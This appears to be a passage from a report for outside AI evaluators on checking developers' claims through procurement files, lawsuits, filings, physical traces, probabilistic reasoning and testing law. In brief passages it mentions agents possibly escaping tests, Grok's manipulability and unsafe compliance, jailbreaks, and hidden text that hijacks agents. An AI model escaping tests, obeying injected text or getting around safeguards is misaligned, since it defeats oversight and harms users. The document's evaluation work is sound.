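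Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law and the danger falls short of SB 53's threshold. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had warned a government body that OpenAI's agents might break out of their tests. It is unclear whether current federal law would protect that person. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which had a better chance of reaching a vote than Grassley's original bill.

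Congress could also weaken the state protections. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. Either bill might remove SB 53's whistleblower rules, depending on its final wording.

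Grassley's bill probably wouldn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR, even if Congress passed it unchanged. He could seek protection for concerns he had raised with managers or a government agency, but he would have to show that those reports contributed to his dismissal. An insider who wants to give an evaluator a confidential document is usually safer consulting a lawyer first and taking the evidence to a public authority.

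## What do procurement files, court papers and physical traces show?

A government that buys an AI product creates records that the developer can't delete. Officials may publish a tender, negotiate a price and terms, review the product's security, test the model and email the seller. In the United States, outsiders can read some of these records online and must request others under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal agencies' records, with nine exemptions.

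| Record | What it can show | How to get it | What often blocks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenders and award notices | What the buyer wanted, who won and for how much | Federal websites, though small purchases may not appear | Secrecy of defence and intelligence work |
| Catalogue listings | Which models are on sale, and the price | Government and resellers' websites, or archived copies | Sellers can take pages down |
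| Contract terms | What the seller promised and what the buyer may test | Sometimes online, usually by request | Commercial confidentiality |
| Security reviews | Whether the product met a set standard | Approval status online, the full file by request | Commercial confidentiality, security |
| The buyer's test results | How the model performed | By request | Protection for internal advice |
| Emails | Who decided what, and when | By request | Protection for internal advice, privacy |

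Two of the exemptions matter most for checking a developer's claims. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from someone else. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information has generally qualified as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. Agencies usually have to warn the company before releasing it, and the company can sue to stop them. The exemption applies more clearly to a developer's own safety documents than to tests the government ran itself.

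Exemption 5 protects drafts and advice that officials wrote before a decision, but usually not the final decision. A request for a signed determination is therefore more likely to succeed than a request for records of the debate that led to it.

### How Grok got onto the government's list

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the whole US government. Its Multiple Award Schedule is a catalogue from which agencies can order at prices GSA has already negotiated. In the summer of 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was added to this catalogue, removed and then added again.

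A source told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that GSA staff met xAI's representatives on 4 June. The documentary evidence starts three weeks later. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that the website of Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, held an xAI service agreement with a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". This is good evidence that the sale was well advanced by late June, but it doesn't show whether GSA had tested the model.

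In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". By mid-August, Carahsoft's page offered xAI's products only to state and local governments, while an archived copy still showed the federal offer. The archived copy shows that the federal offer was withdrawn, but not why. Two sources told WIRED they believed GSA had dropped a planned deal because of the posts. According to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*, WIRED's evidence included emails that chart the deal's collapse, which would be stronger evidence than the sources' beliefs. GSA said publicly only that a model's absence was not a final decision.

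The evidence for Grok's restoration is better. WIRED published a leaked email from Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing service, telling staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* adds that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on GSA's online marketplace by the end of that week, which anyone could check. The email shows that Gruenbaum attributed the instruction to the White House, but not who there gave it or why.

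On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could use Grok 4 and the cheaper Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. It published no safety results with the announcement. The claim that Grok had passed came from an unnamed official quoted in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said that GSA's safety team had tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the July problems, and that the agency's data office had then decided Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The official mentioned no such decision for Grok 4 Fast.

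The order of events is also unclear. In early August, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said on the record that the agency still had to evaluate Grok 3 and 4 before taking them to its safety board. Both were on sale by the end of the month. GSA may have finished its review by then, or it may have listed the models first. A dated copy of the decision would show which came first.

### What GSA's own tests found

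In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* quoted an internal GSA report that a team circulated to senior officials. The team found that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added protections, Grok too often did what it should have refused to do. Citing the same article, Wilkins reports in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok* that GSA considered the model too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate.

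This and the official's September statement could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Whitman had explained in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* that GSA tests a model without a system prompt, then with one, and then with a "negative" one meant to provoke bad behaviour. xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it relied partly on a system prompt to reduce many of the undesirable behaviours it had measured. Grok 4 could therefore have passed with protective instructions and failed without them. The failures would still matter, because an agency that builds its own software on the model may write its own system prompt. To know whether the September statement was fair, an evaluator would need the model version, the pass mark and GSA's scores for each configuration.

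Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA had followed its procedures and would keep Grok in the catalogue, but his quoted statement didn't address the finding. GSA was more cautious with USAi, its own platform where federal staff can try different models. The Journal saw xAI's logo there, but the site offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Readers could have confirmed this themselves, but the explanation came from unnamed people, who said GSA had kept Grok off largely because of safety concerns.

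Unnamed people also described a classified review by the National Security Agency, which reportedly found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find in other models. The review dates from November 2024, eight months before Grok 4 came out, so it is weak evidence about the model GSA later sold.

### Being on sale is not the same as being used

Most federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found more than 400 entries for 2025 that named a supplier. Of these, 234 involved products based on OpenAI's models (including Microsoft's Copilot), 26 involved Anthropic's Claude, and three involved Grok. The three Grok entries were small trials at a national laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters also describes routine uses of Grok at two other agencies, so three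 may be an undercount.

Many entries left the product's name blank, and agencies differ in what they count as a use. Comparisons between years are also risky because some of the growth in entries comes from more agencies reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that 41 agencies reported in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. The inventories also leave out the Pentagon, which has its own deal with xAI. Even so, they are good evidence that few civilian agencies had taken up Grok, though they can't show whether the reason was safety, quality or habit.

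### What a buyer can demand from a developer

A government buyer can ask for far more than an ordinary customer can, but it has to put its demands in the contract. If it never asks for a test, outside evaluators can't get the results through a FOIA request. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. One team at the federal disaster agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it couldn't require the supplier to test the product after the purchase. Another couldn't share its model's outputs with other federal and state bodies because it hadn't secured the rights to them.

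In July 2025, the Pentagon gave four AI companies, including xAI, agreements worth up to $200 million each. These agreements fall outside the normal purchasing rules, and GAO had previously found that agreements of this type risk reducing transparency and accountability.

GSA drafted a standard clause for AI contracts in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would give the government several useful rights:

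- The government could run its own automated tests at any time on the system as its staff use it, and the contractor would have to supply the tools.
- The contractor would have to report a change that materially weakened safeguards within seven days of identifying it.
- The contractor would have to report security incidents within 72 hours and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.
- Before replacing a model, the contractor would have to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to the new one alongside the old, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
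- On request, the contractor would have to hand over existing documents on its testing methods, known biases and limitations.

With these rights, the government could catch unannounced model changes, which outside evaluators have to infer from statistics. But the contractor would decide, at least at first, whether a change was material, and outsiders would see little of the evidence. The draft would require the government to keep the contractor's confidential documents secret unless the law specifically requires disclosure. That promise would also make the documents easier to withhold under Exemption 4. The government would own its test questions and methods and could keep those private too.

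Another term would forbid the AI system from refusing a request because of the developer's discretionary policies. The version officials use could therefore have weaker safeguards than the public product, and results from testing one may not apply to the other.

### When the government keeps the file closed

In July 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen filed FOIA requests about Grok with GSA and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the government's rules on buying AI. Public Citizen's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asks OMB for "final compliance determinations and completed reviews". This wording should make it harder for OMB to use Exemption 5. The law gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but they often take longer. Democracy Forward, a legal group, sued GSA and other agencies after they acknowledged its requests for records on AI policy and then missed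 the deadline.

Members of Congress can ask for records too. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon in March for a copy of its agreement on using Grok in classified systems and for summaries of the GSA and NSA findings. Her letter cites the Journal for those findings, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

The government may also withhold the rules of its tests. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing AI models, under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access. Without that information, outsiders who hear that a model has passed can't tell what the test required.

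### Meta's training data in court

A lawsuit can bring out documents that no agency holds. Each side can demand relevant files from the other, and a judge can punish a company that hides them. Witnesses testify under oath and can face prosecution if they knowingly lie.

When Meta released its Llama 3 models in April 2024, it said that all the training data came from "publicly available sources". The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors were already suing the company for training earlier models on their books. In January 2025, the court released internal messages and memos showing that Meta had used LibGen, a large online collection of pirated books. According to one memo, staff had received approval to use it for Llama 3 after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

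The documents give much better evidence about the data than a test of the model could, because a model may quote a book after seeing either the book itself or long extracts on other websites. They show that the data Meta called "publicly available" included pirated copies, which few readers would have guessed. But they don't quite prove Meta's statement false, since anyone could download books from LibGen.

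Meta had asked Judge Vince Chhabria to keep much of this material sealed. He refused, writing that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets. Other judges may seal documents that do contain trade secrets, and many cases settle before the important files reach the public record.

Sworn testimony can also be less informative than it sounds. Zuckerberg said under oath that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. This is hard to reconcile with the memo, but the memo doesn't record what anyone told him. An evaluator should separate the documents from the lawyers' descriptions of them, because a complaint contains accusations and each side quotes the passages that help it. In June 2025, Chhabria ruled for Meta on whether training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, largely because the plaintiffs' lawyers had made the wrong arguments. The ruling didn't make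 the documents less reliable as evidence of what Meta had done.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a detailed description of its business. If the final version contains a materially false or misleading statement, investors can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so a false claim there carries much more legal risk than one in a blog post. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable, which gives them a reason to check the text.

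Evaluators can use Anthropic's October 2026 filing to check what the company has said about its governance. Anthropic has long presented its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, as a safeguard against putting profit ahead of its mission. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trust elects a majority of the board. This supports an important part of the claim. But a single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the trust's powers can be amended, so someone who had read only about the trust could have overestimated its control.

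The filing can't show how the trustees would act in a dispute over safety. Companies also write filings partly to protect themselves and list many things that might go wrong, so a warning that a model could behave dangerously is not an admission that one has.

Forecasts and estimates are harder to test than facts about share votes. In its filing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the total market for its AI services to businesses and other large organisations at $26.5 trillion, according to Reuters. The low use of Grok in government is a reason to doubt that SpaceX will win much of that market, but it doesn't show that the estimate is false. Under US law, a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is generally not a false statement, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

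### Hot turbines in Memphis

Large AI models need buildings, electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines to power Colossus, the data centre where it trains Grok. It applied for a permit for 15. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, published aerial photographs showing 35. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running and the others were in storage.

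The group then photographed the site from the air with a thermal camera and found that at least 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off substantial heat. If the mayor had been right, at least 18 of those turbines would have been in storage and hot for some other reason. A single flight can't rule out that they had recently been shut off or were running a short test, but neither is likely for so many turbines at once. Repeated flights would test both explanations. The group was campaigning against xAI, but that matters less here than it would for an anonymous account, because other people could fly over the site and check.

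The images couldn't measure pollution or show how much power each turbine was producing. They also didn't prove that xAI had broken the law, because the company and local officials maintained that temporary turbines didn't need a permit in their first year. In July 2025, the county approved 15 turbines with a capacity of up to 247 megawatts.

Power figures like this one can help evaluators check a developer's claims about its computing capacity. xAI has said that Colossus had 200,000 AI chips. If each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, running all of them would take about 280 megawatts. The permitted turbines couldn't supply all of that, so an evaluator would also need to know how much power the site drew from the grid. Enough power would make the claim plausible, but wouldn't prove that xAI had bought the chips.

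### Estimating computing power from above

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres by combining satellite images with permits and companies' statements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. An analyst can count and measure the fans outside a building to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore how much power the chips could use. Multiplying that power by the chips' performance per watt gives the site's computing capacity.

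In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Comparing only electricity use would understate the gap, because Huawei's best chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

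Errors in these steps multiply. If the estimate of Horinger's power and the figure for computing per watt could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.25, and Horinger could have anywhere from 3% to 16% of Colossus 2's capacity. These error sizes are only illustrative, but the 7% estimate would have to be about 14 times too low for the sites to be equal. The conclusion that Horinger is much smaller is therefore far more certain than the 7% figure.

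The type of chip is the hardest part to check from satellite images, because they don't show what is inside a building. If a site's chips are more efficient than the analyst assumed, the site will have more computing capacity than the analyst estimated from the number of fans. Shipping records, purchase contracts or a person who has worked there could identify the chips.

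## How much weight should the combined evidence carry?

An evaluator may have several pieces of evidence about one claim, none of them conclusive. To combine them, the evaluator can give each one a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is false than if it is true. Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard works, and users post complaints about it. If such complaints would appear 60% of the time when the safeguard had failed and 20% of the time when it worked, their ratio is 3. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it should not change the evaluator's confidence in the claim. A ratio below 1 supports the claim.

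### A worked example

Before looking at the evidence, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguard has failed, so the odds of failure are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The evaluator multiplies these odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence, then converts the result to a probability by dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds. The complaints, with a ratio of 3, raise the odds to 0.75 and the probability to 43%. If a retest then finds a problem, with a ratio of 6, the odds rise to 4.5 and the probability to about 82%.

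The evaluator can multiply the ratios like this only if the complaints and the retest are independent. They are independent if, once you know whether the safeguard failed, knowing what one source reported wouldn't help you predict what the other reported. Independent sources may well agree, since both can reveal a real failure.

Suppose instead that users complained only because they had read about the retest. They would have complained whether or not the retest was right, so their complaints add no evidence. The odds rise only to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and the probability to 60%. Many real cases fall between these extremes. If some users had noticed the problem for themselves, the complaints might still have a ratio of 1.5 after allowing for the retest, which would raise the probability to 69%.

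The starting probability matters too. With independent likelihood ratios of 3 and 6, an evaluator who started at 5% would end at 49%, and one who started at 50% would end at 95%. All these numbers are usually judgments, so the evaluator should publish them and let readers substitute their own.

A poorly designed retest can have a ratio close to 1 even if its result looks dramatic. While users were complaining about Claude, the benchmark team BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen by 15 percentage points in a retest, according to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*. But the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had used six tasks and the second 30, VentureBeat reports. On the six tasks in both tests, the model's score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, a change small enough that it could easily happen by chance. Claude Code had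 got worse for many users, but this retest was hardly evidence of it.

### Many reports can have one origin

In circular reporting, several sources appear to confirm a claim but all repeat one original source. If ten websites repeat a complaint that has a ratio of 3, the probability in the example should still be 43%. An evaluator who counted them as ten independent complaints would multiply the odds by 3 ten times and arrive at more than 99.99%.

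In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA later concluded that the reports were based on forged documents and withdrew all three in 2003. One document dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. Anyone who had traced the reports back to the documents could have found this mistake, but counting the reports would not have revealed it.

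To avoid this error, an evaluator can trace each report back to whoever saw the event, ran the test or kept the log. If a report gives no source, its details may show where it came from. Two accurate accounts will share facts, but a shared mistake or unusual phrase suggests copying. The evaluator should then give one ratio to each origin instead of one to each report. For example, the OECD's entry on the Grok images shares an origin with CCDH's count, while The New York Times's count has a separate origin.

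Sources can also be dependent without copying one another. Two evaluators who use the same flawed test questions will tend to make the same mistake, even if they have never been in contact.

### How drug-safety databases look for copies

Drug-safety monitors have a similar problem, because one patient's bad reaction can lead to several reports. The patient and the doctor may both report it, and several drug companies may submit the same published case. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration and found that 901 belonged to sets of duplicates, so the sample described only 1,633 separate cases. One case appeared 21 times. The reports came from 12 safety reviews in which the share of duplicates ranged from zero to 94%, so the overall share may not hold for the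 full database.

Only 16% of the sets of copies agreed on all seven details that the researchers compared, including age, sex and the suspected drugs. An evaluator who removed only exact matches would have missed most of them.

Software called vigiMatch looks for duplicates among the 44 million reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. For each detail in a pair of reports, it compares the probability of the match if both reports describe the same case with the probability if they describe unrelated cases. Two reports that mention the same rare drug therefore score higher than two that mention paracetamol. The software adds the logarithms of these likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and flags the pair if the total is high enough. This assumes the details are independent, although the software corrects for drugs and reactions that often appear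 together.

Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* and found a serious error. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and none of the 15 that a doctor checked were duplicates. The method used worldwide reporting rates, so a match on a drug that was common in that country could look like a rare coincidence. Their new version uses each country's rates and learns from known duplicates how much weight to give each detail. It flagged 409 pairs in the same country, and 6 of the 15 checked were duplicates.

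Of the pairs flagged by the new version across the whole database, 54% of the drug pairs and 92% of the vaccine pairs were duplicates. The new version found 40% to 86% of known drug duplicates, depending on the test set. Some of these sets were easier than usual because many of their duplicates had matching reference numbers, which are rare in practice. A match is therefore a good reason to compare two reports by hand, but not to delete one automatically.

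Evaluators could apply the same reasoning to reports about AI. Two complaints that quote the same odd answer at the same time of day are more likely to be copies than two that only name the same model. But a vaccination campaign produces many similar, genuine reports, and a new AI release may do the same if many people run into the same fault, so treating those complaints as copies would hide the problem.

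### Evidence does not become public at random

Kumar and colleagues note that public reports seldom mention a safety control that worked. In their registry of AI agent incidents, the sources for 390 of the 487 records give no information on how the controls performed. An evaluator who used the other 97 to estimate how often controls fail would probably overestimate the rate, because people report failures more often than successes.

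One remedy is to collect ordinary experiences along with the bad ones. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that pools wage information from rideshare drivers and can therefore estimate average pay as well as underpayment. Drivers who volunteer may still differ from those who don't, but the sample doesn't consist only of complaints.

Popular products also attract more reports. Drug-safety researchers allow for this by comparing shares of reports instead of totals. If 10% of complaints about one chatbot mention invented citations, compared with 2% for other chatbots, the proportional reporting ratio is 5. This isn't a likelihood ratio. Doubling the chatbot's users would probably double both its complaints about invented citations and its other complaints, leaving the ratio unchanged. A news story about its invented citations could still raise the ratio, because more users would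 look for them.

*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (2019) tested this kind of comparison on known drug reactions that take a long time to appear, and found that the comparison detected between 60% and 87% of them. However, *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) warns that methods that do well on established reactions may do worse on new ones, because people report the two differently. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) adds that such comparisons can suggest what to investigate, but can't measure how common a harm is, prove its cause or rank products by safety.

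A source may also publish only favorable results. Suppose a working safeguard passes each test 90% of the time and a failed one passes 50% of the time. If the developer promised in advance to publish the result of a single test, the ratio of the chance of a pass from a failed safeguard to that from a working one is 50/90, or about 0.56, so a pass lowers the probability of failure from 20% to 12%. If the developer ran ten tests and published one pass, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because even a failed safeguard would pass at least one of the ten 99.9% of the time.

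Critics can make the same mistake. If a good safeguard fails on 0.2% of prompts, a critic who tries 1,000 prompts has about an 86% chance of finding at least one failure. That failure refutes a claim that the safeguard never fails, but is very weak evidence that the safeguard is bad. In both cases, the evaluator should ask how many tests the source ran and what happened in the ones it didn't report.

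### When silence is evidence

The absence of reports is good evidence that nothing went wrong only if the channel would probably have caught a failure. Suppose a channel detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. Silence is then 10/95, or about 0.11, times as likely if there was a failure as if there wasn't, so it lowers a 20% probability of failure to below 3%. If the channel detects only 10% of failures, silence lowers the probability only to 19%.

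Voluntary reporting can miss most cases. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, even though this skin reaction is life-threatening.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence that no failure occurred if a failure would have harmed many people. If 50 people were harmed and each independently had a 6% chance of reporting it, there would be only about a 5% chance that nobody did. But if none of them could tell that an AI system was involved, silence from all 50 would be no stronger evidence than silence from one.

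Several tests can also miss a fault for the same reason. Anthropic reported that the Claude Code bug in idle sessions got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. A test that never left a session idle for long enough would have passed with or without the bug. An evaluator can find out how likely a check is to catch a fault by trying it on known faults. Anthropic tried its automated code reviewer on this bug. With enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

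A customer's test may not reach the model being tested. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's filters screened prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt the filters flagged. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. An evaluator who overlooked that entry could have mistaken the weaker model's failures for limits of Fable 5.

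Evaluators can also give too little weight to a failure to find evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some US analysts took years of failed searches for mobile weapons laboratories as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. But a search is more likely to fail if there are no laboratories, so each failure should have made their existence at least slightly less probable. Investigators found no evidence of them after the invasion. Similarly, an evaluator who suspects a developer of cheating shouldn't treat a clean test as evidence of a cover-up.

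### Which channels can test which claims

The table assumes that the evaluator has checked that any documents are genuine and has traced each report to its origin.

| Developer's claim | What could refute it | What could support it | What reveals little or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't do a dangerous task | One test or incident in which it does the task | Repeated failures by skilled testers with full access to the model | Failed attempts through a filtered product |
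| The product rarely makes a certain mistake | A test with realistic questions, or a random sample of outputs | The same test or sample, if it is large enough | The number of complaints or database entries |
| A safeguard blocks certain requests | Saved conversations or a customer's test | Many varied attempts through the same product | Tests of the model through a different interface |
| The model hasn't changed | A comparison with saved answers that rules out changes in settings | The same comparison, if it could detect a small change | The name the model gives itself |
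| The company's agents haven't broken into other organisations | A victim's logs, or traces on public websites | Silence from organisations that would have noticed, though this is weak | Tests of the public product |
| The safety team approved the model before launch | Internal documents, sworn testimony or an insider's account | A dated record of the approval | Good or bad behaviour by the product |
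| A data centre has a certain amount of computing power | Too little electricity or cooling | Enough of both, with evidence of the type of chip | The model's benchmark scores |
| A model used only inside the company is safe | Harm that reaches outsiders, or an insider's evidence | Nothing from outside is enough | Tests of other models, or a lack of public incidents |

Outside evidence can refute the last claim but can't establish it. Hugging Face's logs recorded harm by an OpenAI prototype that no customer could use. If no victim had come forward, outsiders would still not have known whether the prototype was safe, because it could have caused harm inside OpenAI or on systems whose owners didn't notice.

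Even evidence from inside a company may not settle the question. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the results provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", partly because of the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also limited its review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excluded Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator who has only outside evidence about an internal model and finds no sign of harm can honestly conclude only that the model's safety remains untested.

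## What does the law allow an outside evaluator to do?

An evaluator who tests a product without permission runs three risks. The developer may close the evaluator's account, which it can do without going to court. It may sue for breach of contract, since customers accept terms of service when they open an account. The evaluator may also break a statute, such as a law against hacking, and face a private lawsuit or, in serious cases, prosecution. The same test can carry a high risk of one and a low risk of another. For example, asking a chatbot for bomb-making instructions to see whether it refuses may well breach the terms, but it is unlikely to count as hacking.

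### What developers' terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" as long as nobody uses the results to help train a substitute for OpenAI's models. An evaluator may clearly give a model mathematics problems, but sending it 1,000 harmful requests and counting the refusals is both benchmarking and unsolicited safety testing, and the policies don't specify which rule takes priority.

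Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids deliberately bypassing the product's guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", including by jailbreaking (writing prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Its general prohibitions don't mention benchmarking, but they do cover using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without permission. An evaluator who wants to train a small classifier to recognise Claude's answers should therefore ask first.

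Rules on automated collection depend on the product. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, forbid customers to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". European customers' terms contain the same ban, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI EU Terms of Use*. API customers have a separate contract that bans only extraction the service doesn't permit, so a program can send requests and save the answers in the normal way. An evaluator who compares the app with the API should therefore have people type the questions into the app.

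Anthropic also forbids opening several accounts to avoid detection, or using a different account to get around a ban. These rules make it harder to check whether a developer treats an evaluator's account differently from others. Existing customers who ask harmless questions from their own accounts would face less risk.

Researchers can get exceptions, but mostly by asking the developer. OpenAI may exempt named partners case by case. Anthropic has programmes that let approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences work with adjusted safeguards. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bans bypassing safety filters, but allows Google to make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes.

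In March, OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that rewards people for reporting certain flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

An older version of OpenAI's rules, copied by WiredWhite, had a broader exception that let people circumvent safeguards for some kinds of research, but the current policies don't include it. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which ChatGPT users must still follow, OpenAI welcomes research publications and encourages outsiders to study "safety or bias problems" in its models. An evaluator accused of breaking the rules could point to this statement, but it is undated, refers to GPT-3 and doesn't authorise any particular test.

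The restrictions affect more than jailbreaking. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would prohibit research on how easily users can breach guardrails. They also found that OpenAI's limits on predicting crime could stop researchers from using its models to study online warning signs of terrorism, and that Anthropic's limits on inferring emotions could affect social science. OpenAI required its own approval for national-security uses, but they found no direct link for requesting it.

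### What a developer can do about a breach

The most likely penalty for testing without permission is losing an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It cites the film artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney banned after he showed that its image generator could closely reproduce film stills. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that use that account. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing less sensitive tests, waiting for someone else to go first, or sharing findings only with close contacts. These are examples of how the threat of suspension can distort research, and they don't measure how often that happens.

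OpenAI now lets users appeal a suspension. Anthropic may warn users or slow their accounts before suspending them. An evaluator should record slow or missing answers, because enforcement rather than the model may have caused them.

A contract lawsuit is less likely, but could cost far more. To recover money, a company normally has to show that the breach caused a loss that contract law compensates. A few thousand paid API requests cause little direct loss. But a critical report can drive away customers, and the social network X has tried to recover that kind of loss from researchers.

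In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the nonprofit that later counted Grok's images. CCDH had scraped, or automatically collected, public posts for research on hate speech, and X's terms prohibited scraping. X said advertisers had left because of the research, costing it millions of dollars. On 25 March 2024, a federal judge dismissed the case, concluding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech.

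X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026 but hadn't yet ruled, according to *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports CCDH in the case. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages, while another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions at a hearing don't always predict the ruling. A win for X would increase the risk that accurate research leads to a huge damages claim, but X might still be free to close researchers' accounts even if it loses.

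X also lost a scraping case against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data. The judge held that copyright law overrode X's contract claims over public posts. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) notes that X had only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, and that a company that owned the content might have done better. An evaluator could make a similar argument about saved ChatGPT answers, because OpenAI's consumer terms give users any rights OpenAI has in them. But this was one trial court's decision, and Skadden considers it a significant departure from earlier cases.

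The court also rejected a claim based on terms that X changed after it sued, according to *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers*. Evaluators should save a dated copy of the terms with their test logs. OpenAI promises consumers 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, but other changes can take effect immediately.

### When does testing become hacking?

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. It allows criminal charges and, if the loss is large enough, private lawsuits. For evaluators, the main question is whether breaking a website's terms makes their access unauthorised.

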